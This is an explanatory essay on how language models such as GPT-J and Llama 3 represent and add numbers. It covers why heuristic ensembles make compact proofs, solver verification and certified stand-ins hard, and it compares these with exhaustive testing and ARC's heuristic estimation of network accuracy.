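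Additional training can make these circles cleaner. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with several versions adapted by LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. After this training, the values in layer 18 lie closer to ideal circles. A closer fit would reduce the part of the calculation that a proof has to treat as error, although this fit is again only an average.

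### How far the accounts agree

Much of the difference between the first two papers is a matter of description, even though one title rules out an algorithm and the other names one. Suppose a neuron receives the wave cos(2π(s − 4)/10), where *s* is the sum, and becomes active when the wave exceeds 0.9. The wave is 1 when the sum ends in 4 and at most 0.81 otherwise. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron by its wave, and Nikankin and colleagues by the rule "the result ends in 4", and both descriptions would be correct.

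The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this account. The last-digit path corresponds to the circle with ten positions, and the size path corresponds roughly to the line and the largest circle. Helices describe how the models represent numbers, while heuristics describe when particular neurons activate and which answers they promote.

Researchers still disagree about how much a short description leaves out. Waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all repeat after 100, so they can't by themselves explain why neuron 9,208 responds to 254 but not to 154. The line could separate the two, but Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix only to numbers below 100, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which a few waves don't describe well. Nikankin and colleagues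 regard the waves as one part of a larger mechanism.

The evidence suggests that these models represent numbers in a compact, periodic form, and that many neurons, which contribute unequally and are partly redundant, turn this representation into answers. This helical representation is a good candidate for the core of an idealised model. But the known formulas lose about a quarter of GPT-J's reduced performance, and they fit Llama 3.1 8B less well, although it adds far more accurately than GPT-J.

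### How often the models are wrong

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested each model on every pair of operands from 0 to 99, so their figures are exact for the prompts they used. Nikankin and colleagues measured accuracy for operands from 0 to 300, leaving out problems whose answers were too large for a single token. Their prompts contained only the addition problem, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's began with a short text such as "Output ONLY a number."

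| Model | Operands 0–99, with introductory text | Operands 0–300, sum only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | – | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | – |

Llama 3.1 8B gets about 200 of the 10,000 smaller sums wrong. Llama 3 70B was no more accurate at addition than Llama 3 8B, though it has almost nine times as many weights.

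The sharp drop for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B has at least two possible causes. Most sums in the larger domain involve bigger numbers, since only about 11% of its pairs have both operands below 100. The prompts also differ, and Kantamneni and Tegmark got significantly worse results when they left out the introductory text. The two sets of figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

Neither study covers longer numbers, because both depend on each number being one token. Llama 3 splits numbers of four or more digits into several tokens, and Gemma 2 9B makes each digit a separate token. Such models need extra steps to combine a number's tokens, so the mechanisms described above may explain little about how they add ten-digit numbers.

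GPT-J's errors also give evidence about how it adds. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry, so the data did not support Kantamneni and Tegmark's initial suspicion that the model was losing carries.

They trace the errors to the final step instead. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers ten above or below the correct answer also score highly. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why GPT-J's wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

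A mechanism that combines a last digit with an estimate of size would produce the same pattern. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. The last digit would be right, and the answer would be 10 too low without any error in carrying.

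## Why each guarantee gets harder when many heuristics vote

The partial rules in a heuristic ensemble act like votes, and the answer with the highest total wins. This makes compact proofs looser and gives logic solvers more cases to search. Testing every pair of operands in a fixed domain can still certify the sums and takes the same amount of computation, but the ensemble removes most reasons to expect the same result outside that domain.

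### Four hundred small uncertainties

Suppose 400 neurons affect the margin on a group of questions. An idealised model describes each neuron by a rule, and together the rules predict a margin of 5. On any question in the group, each neuron's real contribution can differ from its rule's prediction by 0.05.

A proof has to allow for all 400 errors favouring the wrong answer, which would reduce the margin by 400 × 0.05 = 20. If the errors have random, independent signs, most of them cancel out. Their typical total is √400 × 0.05 = 1, and the chance that they exceed the margin of 5 is about one in three million. The network would almost certainly answer correctly, but the worst-case argument couldn't certify any question in the group.

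The uncertainty arises because one calculation covers many questions. Computing all 400 contributions exactly for each question would remove it, but that amounts to exhaustive testing.

The typical total error of 1 assumes that the neurons' errors are independent, which may not hold in a real ensemble. The neurons read the same internal values, so a question that throws one off may throw off others too. If each pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.1, the typical total would be 6.4, and the network would often be wrong. The calculation with random signs assumes that the errors don't align in this way, but a proof has to show it.

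The proof succeeds if the average uncertainty per neuron is smaller than the average contribution per neuron to the margin, however many neurons there are. Here, the 400 neurons contribute an average of 5/400 = 0.0125 each, and the uncertainty of 0.05 is four times that, so the proof fails. If the rules were accurate to within 0.01, the worst-case total error would be 4, which is less than the margin of 5, and the proof would succeed. It would also succeed with ten times as many neurons of the same kind, because the margin would be 50 and the worst-case total 40.

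The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B are far from that accurate. The researchers were looking for recognisable patterns rather than formulas that predict a neuron's contribution. About 290 of the 3,200 influential neurons match none of their rules, and the researchers saw no clear pattern when they inspected such neurons by eye. A proof would have to allow for everything these neurons can do.

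A proof would also have to cover the roughly 226,000 less influential neurons in the same 16 layers, even though the researchers could replace these with their averages in the experiments. If each of them could shift the margin by only 0.0001, together they could shift it by about 23.

This does not yet count errors that pass from one layer to the next. Gross and colleagues found that even in the maximum-finding network, which has a single attention head, small errors in four matrices multiplied until the bound was useless. In Llama 3 8B, neurons in layer 31 take inputs that all the earlier layers have contributed to.

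### Sorting questions by the rules that apply

A compact proof saves work by putting questions into groups and checking each group once. With an ensemble, it is natural to group questions by which rules apply, so that the same neurons respond to every question in a group. For operands from 0 to 999, this grouping may save no work.

If one set of rules covers ranges of ten, such as 110 to 119, and another covers last digits, each combination of the 100 ranges and 10 last digits fits exactly one operand. For example, 117 is the only number from 110 to 119 that ends in 7. The million pairs of operands therefore fall into a million groups of one pair each.

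| Rules used to group the pairs | Groups | Pairs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Range of ten for each operand | 10,000 | 100 |
| Last digit of each operand | 100 | 10,000 |
| Range of ten and last digit | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Broader ranges have the same problem because they overlap. In Nikankin and colleagues' list of rules, the ranges of 30 start ten numbers apart, so knowing which of them contain an operand narrows it down to about ten numbers. The list also includes remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which have 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 combinations, enough to give every number from 0 to 999 a different one.

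Ignoring some of the rules gives larger groups but also larger errors. If pairs are grouped by range alone, the 100 pairs from 110–119 and 130–139 form one group. Their sums run from 240 to 258, so the group has 19 different correct answers, and everything the last-digit neurons do counts as uncertainty.

The saving would return if the ranges and last digits could be checked separately. Write the operands as 10*A* + *u* and 10*B* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are the last digits, and let *k* be 1 if *u* + *v* produces a carry and 0 otherwise. Suppose the range neurons respond only to *A*, *B* and *k*, and treat all candidate answers in the same range of ten alike. Suppose also that the last-digit neurons respond only to *u* and *v*, and treat all candidates with the same last digit alike.

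There are then 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases in which the range neurons must score the right range highest, and 100 cases in which the last-digit neurons must score the right digit highest. A wrong answer has the wrong range, the wrong last digit or both, so it scores lower than the right answer on at least one of the two and no higher on the other. So 20,100 checks would certify all million pairs. For 117 + 137, one check would show that the range neurons score the 250s highest when *A* = 11, *B* = 13 and there is a carry. Another would show that the last-digit neurons score 4 highest when both last digits are 7.

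A real neuron's contribution can depend on both parts together. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place and most strongly to those ending in 64. A proof of this kind would have to count the mixed part of that neuron's behaviour as error.

The successful proofs for small networks all used some structure that lets one check cover many cases. In the maximum-finding network, checking sequences with few distinct numbers covers the others. In the permutation networks, the idealised margin is the same for every question, so it only has to be computed once. In modular addition, one integral describes hundreds of neurons.

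The three attention heads in Llama 3 8B that copy the operands and the operator may offer a partial saving of this sort. When Nikankin and colleagues stopped information from earlier tokens from reaching the positions these heads read, the circuit performed as well as before, so what each head copies seems to depend only on the token it reads. If this were exactly true, a verifier could calculate the copied values once for each of the 1,000 numbers instead of once for each pair. But the ensemble of heuristics is in the MLPs in the second half of the network, which combine both operands.

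### Several features in one neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof. This would be especially useful for an ensemble, because nobody could work through thousands of neurons by hand. But several features usually feed each neuron, and the simplest version of the proof counts all but the strongest feature as error, which is a small-scale version of the problem with voting heuristics.

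Suppose five features add 3, 2, 1, −2 and −2 to a neuron's input. The total is 2, so the neuron outputs 2 after the ReLU. The strongest feature alone would give 3, an error of 1. But the proof adds up the sizes of the other four contributions, so it allows for an error of 7. The strongest feature supplies 30% of the summed sizes of all five contributions, which is also the average that *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports for an ordinary crosscoder.

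The researchers tested the effect of penalising weaker contributions during training. They kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in a middle layer of their story-writing model, then measured how much of the crosscoder's performance remained. The ordinary crosscoder retained 10%, and one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. A heavier penalty made the strongest features even more dominant, but the crosscoder was then only half as good at standing in for that layer.

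The crosscoder's reconstruction was also worse in deeper layers. It scored above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last, on a scale where a model with one MLP layer switched off scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

The study's formula for the error that interacting features cause covers only MLP layers. The researchers have begun to study attention and found that only a few pairs of features interact strongly in an example text, but they haven't dealt with layer normalisation. In their experiments, they also choose the strongest feature separately for each input. They expect the proof can be extended to allow this, but haven't shown it.

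None of the experiments involve arithmetic, and addition would probably be a hard case. In the proof as outlined, the approximate output of a layer is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. If each feature describes only one operand, the logits that come out of this approximation have the form

logit(c) = f(a, c) + g(b, c)

No network of this form can always find the last digit of a sum. If we add up the logits of the correct last digits over all 100 pairs of last digits *a* and *b*, every combination of *a* and *c* occurs exactly once in the total, and so does every combination of *b* and *c*. The same is true if we add up the logits of the answers that are one too high (counting 0 as one more than 9), so the two totals are equal. The average margin over these wrong answers is therefore zero, and the network can't be right on all 100 pairs, because that would require a positive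 margin on each.

The layer that combines the two digits would thus always have a large error under the one-feature approximation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also describes a version that keeps two or more features per neuron and adds a correction for each pair. For two features that contribute 3 and −2, the correction is

ReLU(3 − 2) − ReLU(3) − ReLU(−2) = 1 − 3 − 0 = −2

Two features per neuron would be enough to represent one digit from each operand. But the number of terms in an exact correction grows exponentially with the number of features it covers, so this version is practical only if a few features dominate each neuron. An ensemble in which many rules feed the same neuron wouldn't meet that condition.

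### More cases for a solver

A logic solver can work without an explanation of the ensemble, but it has to account for every neuron whose state is uncertain. If 400 ReLU units can each be on or off within the range of inputs being checked, there are about 10¹²⁰ combinations. Bounds rule out many of these, but they work best when a few units decide the output. When hundreds of units contribute similar amounts, fixing the state of one barely changes the bound on the margin.

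With smaller input ranges, more neurons would stay either on or off throughout each range. For an ensemble, though, the ranges would have to be very small. As an operand increases from 0 to 999, a neuron that responds to numbers ending in 7 switches on and off 100 times. A range in which no last-digit neuron changes state contains only one number, so we would again need the million groups from the table.

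The solver also can't easily treat an operand as a continuous quantity. The language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied place numbers on a circle according to their last digit. The numbers from 250 to 259 are spread evenly around it, so any continuous region that contains all ten positions and the points between them also contains the centre, which corresponds to no last digit. The solver would find apparent violations there, although no number puts the model in that state. To avoid them, it would have to consider the numbers one at a time.

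Language models also contain operations that ReLU networks don't have. Llama 3 uses the smooth function x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) in its MLPs, and splitting the input range never makes this function exactly linear. Between −2 and 2, the curve fits between two parallel lines 0.76 apart vertically. Splitting the range at zero reduces that gap to about 0.15 in each half, whereas the same split would leave no uncertainty for a ReLU. Each neuron in Llama 3 then multiplies the result by a second expression that also depends on the input, so the solver has to bound a product as well.

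Normalisation makes every value depend on all the others. Suppose a list has two entries, the first anywhere between 0 and 3 and the second exactly 4, and the network divides both by the list's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The length is between 4 and 5, so bounding the first entry and the length separately gives a limit of 3/4 for the normalised first entry. But the first entry can be 3 only when the length is 5, so the true limit is 3/5. A language model normalises twice in each layer, on lists with thousands of entries.

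Softmax may cause less trouble here than elsewhere. The three heads that copy the operands and the operator each attend to a single position on every prompt, so their attention weights hardly vary within one prompt format. A solver could probably treat these weights as constants with only a small error.

Solvers work best on small circuits, but an ensemble of heuristics may not contain a small circuit that is exact. In Somani's work, the only bracket circuit that passed its test kept all 144 attention heads.

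### Certifying a readable stand-in

Many descriptions of what happens inside a language model actually describe a simpler network trained to imitate parts of it. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is an example. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses formal verification to find how far such a network can depart from the real model.

They first looked for small edits to a sentence that change the description. In five openly available language models, they replaced words with synonyms or had a model rephrase the sentence, then compared the 20 strongest features before and after. After a single synonym replacement, the stand-in for GPT-2's internal values kept an average of roughly 11 of the 20 in the worst cases they could find. After a full rephrasing, it kept about five. Some of this loss comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction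 of the next word for 21% of the single-word edits.

For the formal part, Ladner and Althoff took a region of internal values around a sentence and its paraphrases. They combined one layer of the model and its stand-in into a single network that outputs the difference between the two. A verifier then searched for the smallest number δ that no entry of the difference can exceed anywhere in the region. They proved that this procedure is sound and used the proof assistant Lean to check the steps they had added to the existing verifier. An ordinary search for points in the region where the difference is large gave a lower limit on the true δ.

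The gap was considerable in every layer of GPT-2 and grew in the later ones. Both limits rose, so the growth can't be due only to looseness in the verifier. The stand-ins are less faithful in later layers, which is a bad sign for explanations of addition because the neurons that matter most in Llama 3 8B are in the second half of the network.

Special training that changed only the stand-in, not the language model, reduced the certified gap by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive every change in the region.

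As with the 400 neurons, a bound on each entry can still be too weak to guarantee an answer. GPT-2's internal lists have 768 entries. Suppose, with invented figures, that two answers' rows in the unembedding differ by 0.1 in every entry, and that the verifier has certified an error of at most δ = 0.1 in each entry just before the unembedding. The margin could then shift by up to 768 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.7, whereas errors with random signs would shift it by about 0.3.

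Each guarantee covers one layer. The guarantees can be combined only if every possible output of one layer lies within the region certified for the next. The certified regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in one layer of GPT-2.

The study shows how much error remains when someone turns a readable description of a language model into a certified one. It doesn't show that a heuristic ensemble is impossible to certify, because it has no arithmetic task and a stand-in for the model can be inaccurate even when the model itself adds correctly.

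The running time would also be a problem. Checking one layer on one sentence took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. At that speed, checking the 12 layers of GPT-2 on a million sums would take about 32 years.

### A million sums in one prompt format

Exhaustive testing takes the same computation whether a network adds by one algorithm or by thousands of rules. Llama 3 8B needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a prompt such as "226+68=" has four tokens. A million questions therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 11 minutes on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. About half the sums are 1,000 or more and need a second token for the answer, which adds a minute or two.

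Nikankin and colleagues have already done something close to this. They ran the model on every prompt with operands from 0 to 300, including 90,601 addition prompts, to calculate each component's average activity. A single GPU was enough for their experiments with Llama 3 8B.

A full test would establish the model's exact accuracy on three-digit addition, in one prompt format, on the machine that ran the test. At this size, a compact proof or solver is unlikely to be a better way to get that guarantee.

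A tester can't infer an ensemble's untested answers from tested ones, whereas 200 cases cover every sum for a network that provably adds column by column. In an ensemble, going from 117 + 137 to 118 + 137 changes the last digits, the remainders and whether the first operand is even, so a different set of neurons determines the answer. Swapping the operands may also change the result, because different attention heads copy the first and the second. Random sampling remains valid because it doesn't depend on the mechanism.

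### Longer numbers and other prompts

A guarantee for three-digit numbers would be much more useful if it extended to four digits. For a network that adds exactly, column by column, it could extend to numbers of any length. We can't extend it this way for an ensemble of heuristics, because a rule like "the sum is between 250 and 259" has no obvious counterpart for sums in the thousands.

*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) looked for a general method in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which reads each digit as a separate token. The study compared how the model handles different combinations of operand lengths, up to nine digits. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that does well at it to learn general rules, but they report that Gemma 2 2B did not. Testing every pair of three-digit numbers would therefore reveal little about how the model handles longer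 ones.

How a sum is written can matter as much as its size. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trains small networks on two-digit sums such as 49+07=056, then tests them in steps to separate the possible causes of failure. One test keeps the same numbers but writes them with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056. Others use real three-digit numbers, first without a carry into the hundreds (241+320) and then with one (289+173). Testing all 10,000 two-digit pairs in the original layout would prove nothing about any of these cases, including the same sums written with an extra zero.

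An addition problem can be given to a language model in a practically unlimited number of layouts and wordings. GPT-J's accuracy differed a lot between two studies that used different prompts and ranges of numbers. A result for addition doesn't carry over to subtraction either, because the important neurons are partly different. When Nikankin and colleagues compared pairs of operations, the neurons important for both made up on average 54% of those important for either.

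One possible way around the length problem is to make the model write out each step of a general method. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gave language models sums of 5 to 35 digits and, in one version of the task, a rule to apply once per digit. At each step the model adds a single column and writes down the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far. If a model always did this step correctly, the argument that column addition works on paper would also show that the model could add numbers of any length.

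The researchers checked each step against the state the model had written just before. In one case the model put a 0 at the front of its running answer at every step but still gave the correct final sum. That sum evidently didn't come from the written steps, so checking either one wouldn't have certified the other. Each step also appears in a different, ever longer text, so it isn't one of 200 fixed cases. The study used 100 random sums for each length, and even a perfect score on those would only show that the failure rate was below about 3%.

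### Undiscovered structure

A mechanism may look like an ensemble only because nobody has understood it yet. In the modular adders that Yip and colleagues studied, about a hundred neurons serve each frequency, and no single neuron determines the answer. Someone who listed the inputs that activate each neuron could have described them as hundreds of unrelated rules. But together the neurons approximate a single integral, with each one contributing a rectangle under the curve. This description gave a loose error bound without running the neurons on every pair of inputs.

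Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that something similar could be true of their own account. They defined the types of rules themselves, from patterns that people can recognise, and suggest that future work look for a method without this human bias. Their definitions are also approximate. For example, they record a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 as a rule for 100 to 200, because that is the nearest range on their list. A different set of concepts might describe the same neurons with fewer rules and smaller errors. The helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, and the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues sorted by period, suggest that at least part of the mechanism has a shorter description.

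They also limit their conclusion to models that read several digits as one token. People add reliably by separating the digits, and a model that reads digits separately might learn to do the same. The finding for Gemma 2 2B counts against this as a general rule, but that is one fairly small model from 2024.

No theorem cited here shows that a particular ensemble has no short proof. Verification is NP-complete, so no quick method is likely to work for every network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. Wu and colleagues got bounds of practically zero for some accurate networks, which shows that one proof method failed, but another might succeed. Gross and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. They mention error correction in networks with random weights as an example, but call the idea speculation.

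Reading all eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B once takes about an eight-millionth of the operations needed to test a million sums. That gap leaves room for a shorter proof, but nobody knows whether any calculation between the two could certify the model's answers.

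## Estimating accuracy without a worst-case proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, doubts that anyone will ever prove guarantees for large networks. A proof has to bound every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including ways that are irrelevant to the task. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes calculating a best guess of the network's accuracy from its weights, treating unexplained parts of the network as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

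### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the principle behind this proposal in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it earlier. Mathematicians often use it informally, for example to estimate what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If even and odd counts are equally likely, the best guess is one half. If the numbers are also independent, like coin tosses, the true fraction would typically lie within about 0.0015 percentage points of one half. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second.

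A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a description of a calculation and any known arguments about its structure, and returns a best guess of the result. Here, "heuristic" describes the reasoning about a network, not the partial rules a language model may use to add. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate may change when someone supplies a new argument.

The main open problem that Christiano and colleagues pose is to find an estimator that accepts good arguments of this kind and isn't misled by spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests one requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

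### Counting surprise in bits

ARC scores an explanation by the number of bits needed to state it plus the bits of surprise that remain in the network's behaviour once we know the explanation. Lower scores are better. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

ARC demonstrates this on a small logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs, although it looks random.

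| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, "true" and "false" are equally likely for each output, so each output carries one bit of surprise. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit. Because an OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, this reduces the surprise of each "true" output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

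The NOT gates follow a pattern across the two halves, which takes 15 more bits to describe. This pattern makes the final gate's two inputs slightly more likely to differ, with a correlation of −0.125, and raises the chance of "true" to 78.1%. That improvement is barely enough to justify the extra bits.

The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this for seven pairs of gates takes seven bits. One half is now the negation of the other, just as "not (*x* and *y*)" means the same as "(not *x*) or (not *y*)". A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

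This explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation need not be one. As an invented example, suppose a network correctly adds all million pairs of operands from 0 to 999. There are 1,999 possible answers, so its behaviour carries about 11 million bits of surprise. Suppose also that a list of 3,200 neuron rules takes 100 bits per rule and gives each correct answer a probability of 90%. The rules take 320,000 bits and the remaining surprise is 152,000 bits, for a total of 472,000. The rules therefore explain most of the network's behaviour, although they don't prove that any sum is correct. ARC would accept even a lookup table as an explanation if nothing else had a lower total.

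### A second look at the maximum-finding network

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives a heuristic estimate of accuracy for the network that Gross and colleagues studied in their work on compact proofs, which ARC supported. The calculation roughly follows their cubic proof, but approximates error terms that the proof bounds. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are.

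Unlike the bound, the estimate can exceed the true accuracy. Gabriel Wu also estimates "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, rather than accuracy. A network that always gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and another answer 40% has an accuracy of 100% but a soft accuracy of 60%. His estimate also covers only sequences without repeated numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, this leaves out 9% of sequences, including difficult ones such as 40 with three copies of 39.

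### Adding up many small votes

A heuristic estimate is most useful where worst-case errors add up. In the earlier example of 400 neurons, the worst-case argument couldn't certify the answer to any question. Treating the neurons' departures from their rules as independent gives an estimated failure rate of about one in three million.

That figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. If each pair of departures had a correlation of 0.1, the estimated failure rate would be about 22%. The estimator therefore must check the weights for correlations. The 400 neurons form 79,800 pairs, which is manageable, but correlations can also involve three or more neurons.

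An estimate can miss a rare but systematic failure, such as the loss of a long carry. Suppose a network passes a carry to the left as a signal that starts at 1, and the carry is lost only if the signal falls below 0.5. Crossing a digit pair that sums to 9 changes the signal by 0.1, but the estimator has no information about the direction. If the directions are independent and equally likely to be up or down, six crossings destroy the carry only when all six changes are downward, which has a 1 in 64 chance.

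In the real network, the same weights might handle every crossing and always lower the signal. After six crossings the signal would be 0.4, and the network would lose the carry every time. Fewer than two in a million random ten-digit sums contain such a carry, so the estimate of overall accuracy would still be almost perfect, and comparing it with a random sample wouldn't reveal the mistake.

ARC conjectures that a failure like this always has a reason, which someone could give to the estimator. Here the reason is that the crossings share weights. This conjecture, called the no-coincidence principle, doesn't ensure that anyone will find the reason in time. One ARC researcher acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that an estimate built on independence can perform terribly, and that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which hidden structure has to be pointed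 out.

### Why not just test a random sample?

An obvious objection to heuristic estimates is that a random sample already estimates accuracy, with a known level of confidence and no assumptions about how the network works. At the speed assumed earlier, Llama 3 8B could answer 10,000 three-digit sums in about seven seconds. A heuristic estimate takes far more human effort and has no comparable confidence level.

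In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network, some heuristic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a network with 95% accuracy, 10,000 random tests typically estimate that accuracy with an error of about 0.2 percentage points. The estimator would have to match that error using no more computation than the tests.

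An "explanation" could simply state the network's accuracy, so ARC's conjecture requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. For an adder, these could be its accuracy for each possible first operand. The estimator only has to do well on average over these questions, so it could still miss a fault that affects a single operand.

The estimator may run the network on some inputs, but it can't assume that the network behaves the same way on the rest. If we know nothing about a network that adds modulo 113, the default guess for its accuracy is 1/113, or 0.9%. If the network then answers 100 of the 12,769 questions correctly, the estimate rises only to 1.7%, because the estimate for each of the other questions stays at 1/113. A tester who drew those 100 questions at random would conclude that the accuracy is probably at least 97%. Without an explanation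 of the network's behavior, the heuristic estimate is clearly worse than the tester's.

Its advantage should be in estimating rare events, provided the structure is known. Suppose a failure requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC calculates that finding this rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tests, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The chance that a carry runs through all ten digits was calculated by the same kind of multiplication, which is valid there because random digits are independent. But if one hidden cause produced all three conditions, the true failure rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

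ARC has also tried such estimates on trained language models. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of estimating how often a transformer produces a particular rare token. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the model's internals beat simple sampling, and the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

### Networks with random weights

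*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a particular network's average output over random inputs without running the network. The method is more efficient than sampling on untrained networks.

The method follows the distribution of internal values from layer to layer. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Then *x* − *y* has variance 2, and the average of ReLU(*x* − *y*) is about 0.56. A second unit that computes ReLU(*y* − *x*) has the same average. The two units are never active together, so the average of their product is 0. Treating them as independent would give 0.56 × 0.56, or about 0.32. Recording how pairs of units vary together corrects this error, and statistics for groups of three or four units capture more complicated relationships.

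In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, they were less efficient than sampling once they included the statistics for groups of four. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width when the required error is small enough.

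They also tested rare events, the main reason for the work. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take, the estimates had a typical relative error below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million. A sample of that size would almost never contain such an event.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs often take longer to run than sampling does, because the researchers didn't optimise them for the hardware.

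Training is a bigger obstacle. In a network with random weights, complicated relationships among many units are weak, so the estimator can ignore most of them. Training can make some of these relationships important, and the estimator would then need advice about which to track. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that finding this advice will probably require a record of the training process. Someone estimating the accuracy of another company's language model may not have that record.

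### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, for testing explanations. None of the three that ARC discusses in detail adds. They read a list of random numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. After each number *x*, the network updates its list of hidden values *h* by the rule

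h ← ReLU(W·h + w·x)

where the tables *W* and *w* stay the same at every step. A final table turns the hidden values into one logit per position.

The smallest network has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six input regions. In four regions, comparing the two coefficients shows that the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be equal for the network to always be right, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC calculates an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of tests for similar precision.

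The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions for 4, and the near-equality in the other two regions for 22. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly had to select the weights with about that much precision.

This analysis goes through the regions one by one, much as a logic solver splits cases, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

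The third network has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One roughly stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another compares the latest number with the largest so far. Extending the idea, they built a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy with 22 hidden units. But they couldn't work out the dense connections of most of the other 11 units in the trained network or handle the growing errors in their approximations, so they have no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

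ARC has published this network as a challenge. To meet it, an estimator must match the efficiency of sampling on average over many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, because it could get a single network right by luck. ARC says it would consider success on most of its larger networks, including this one, a major research breakthrough.
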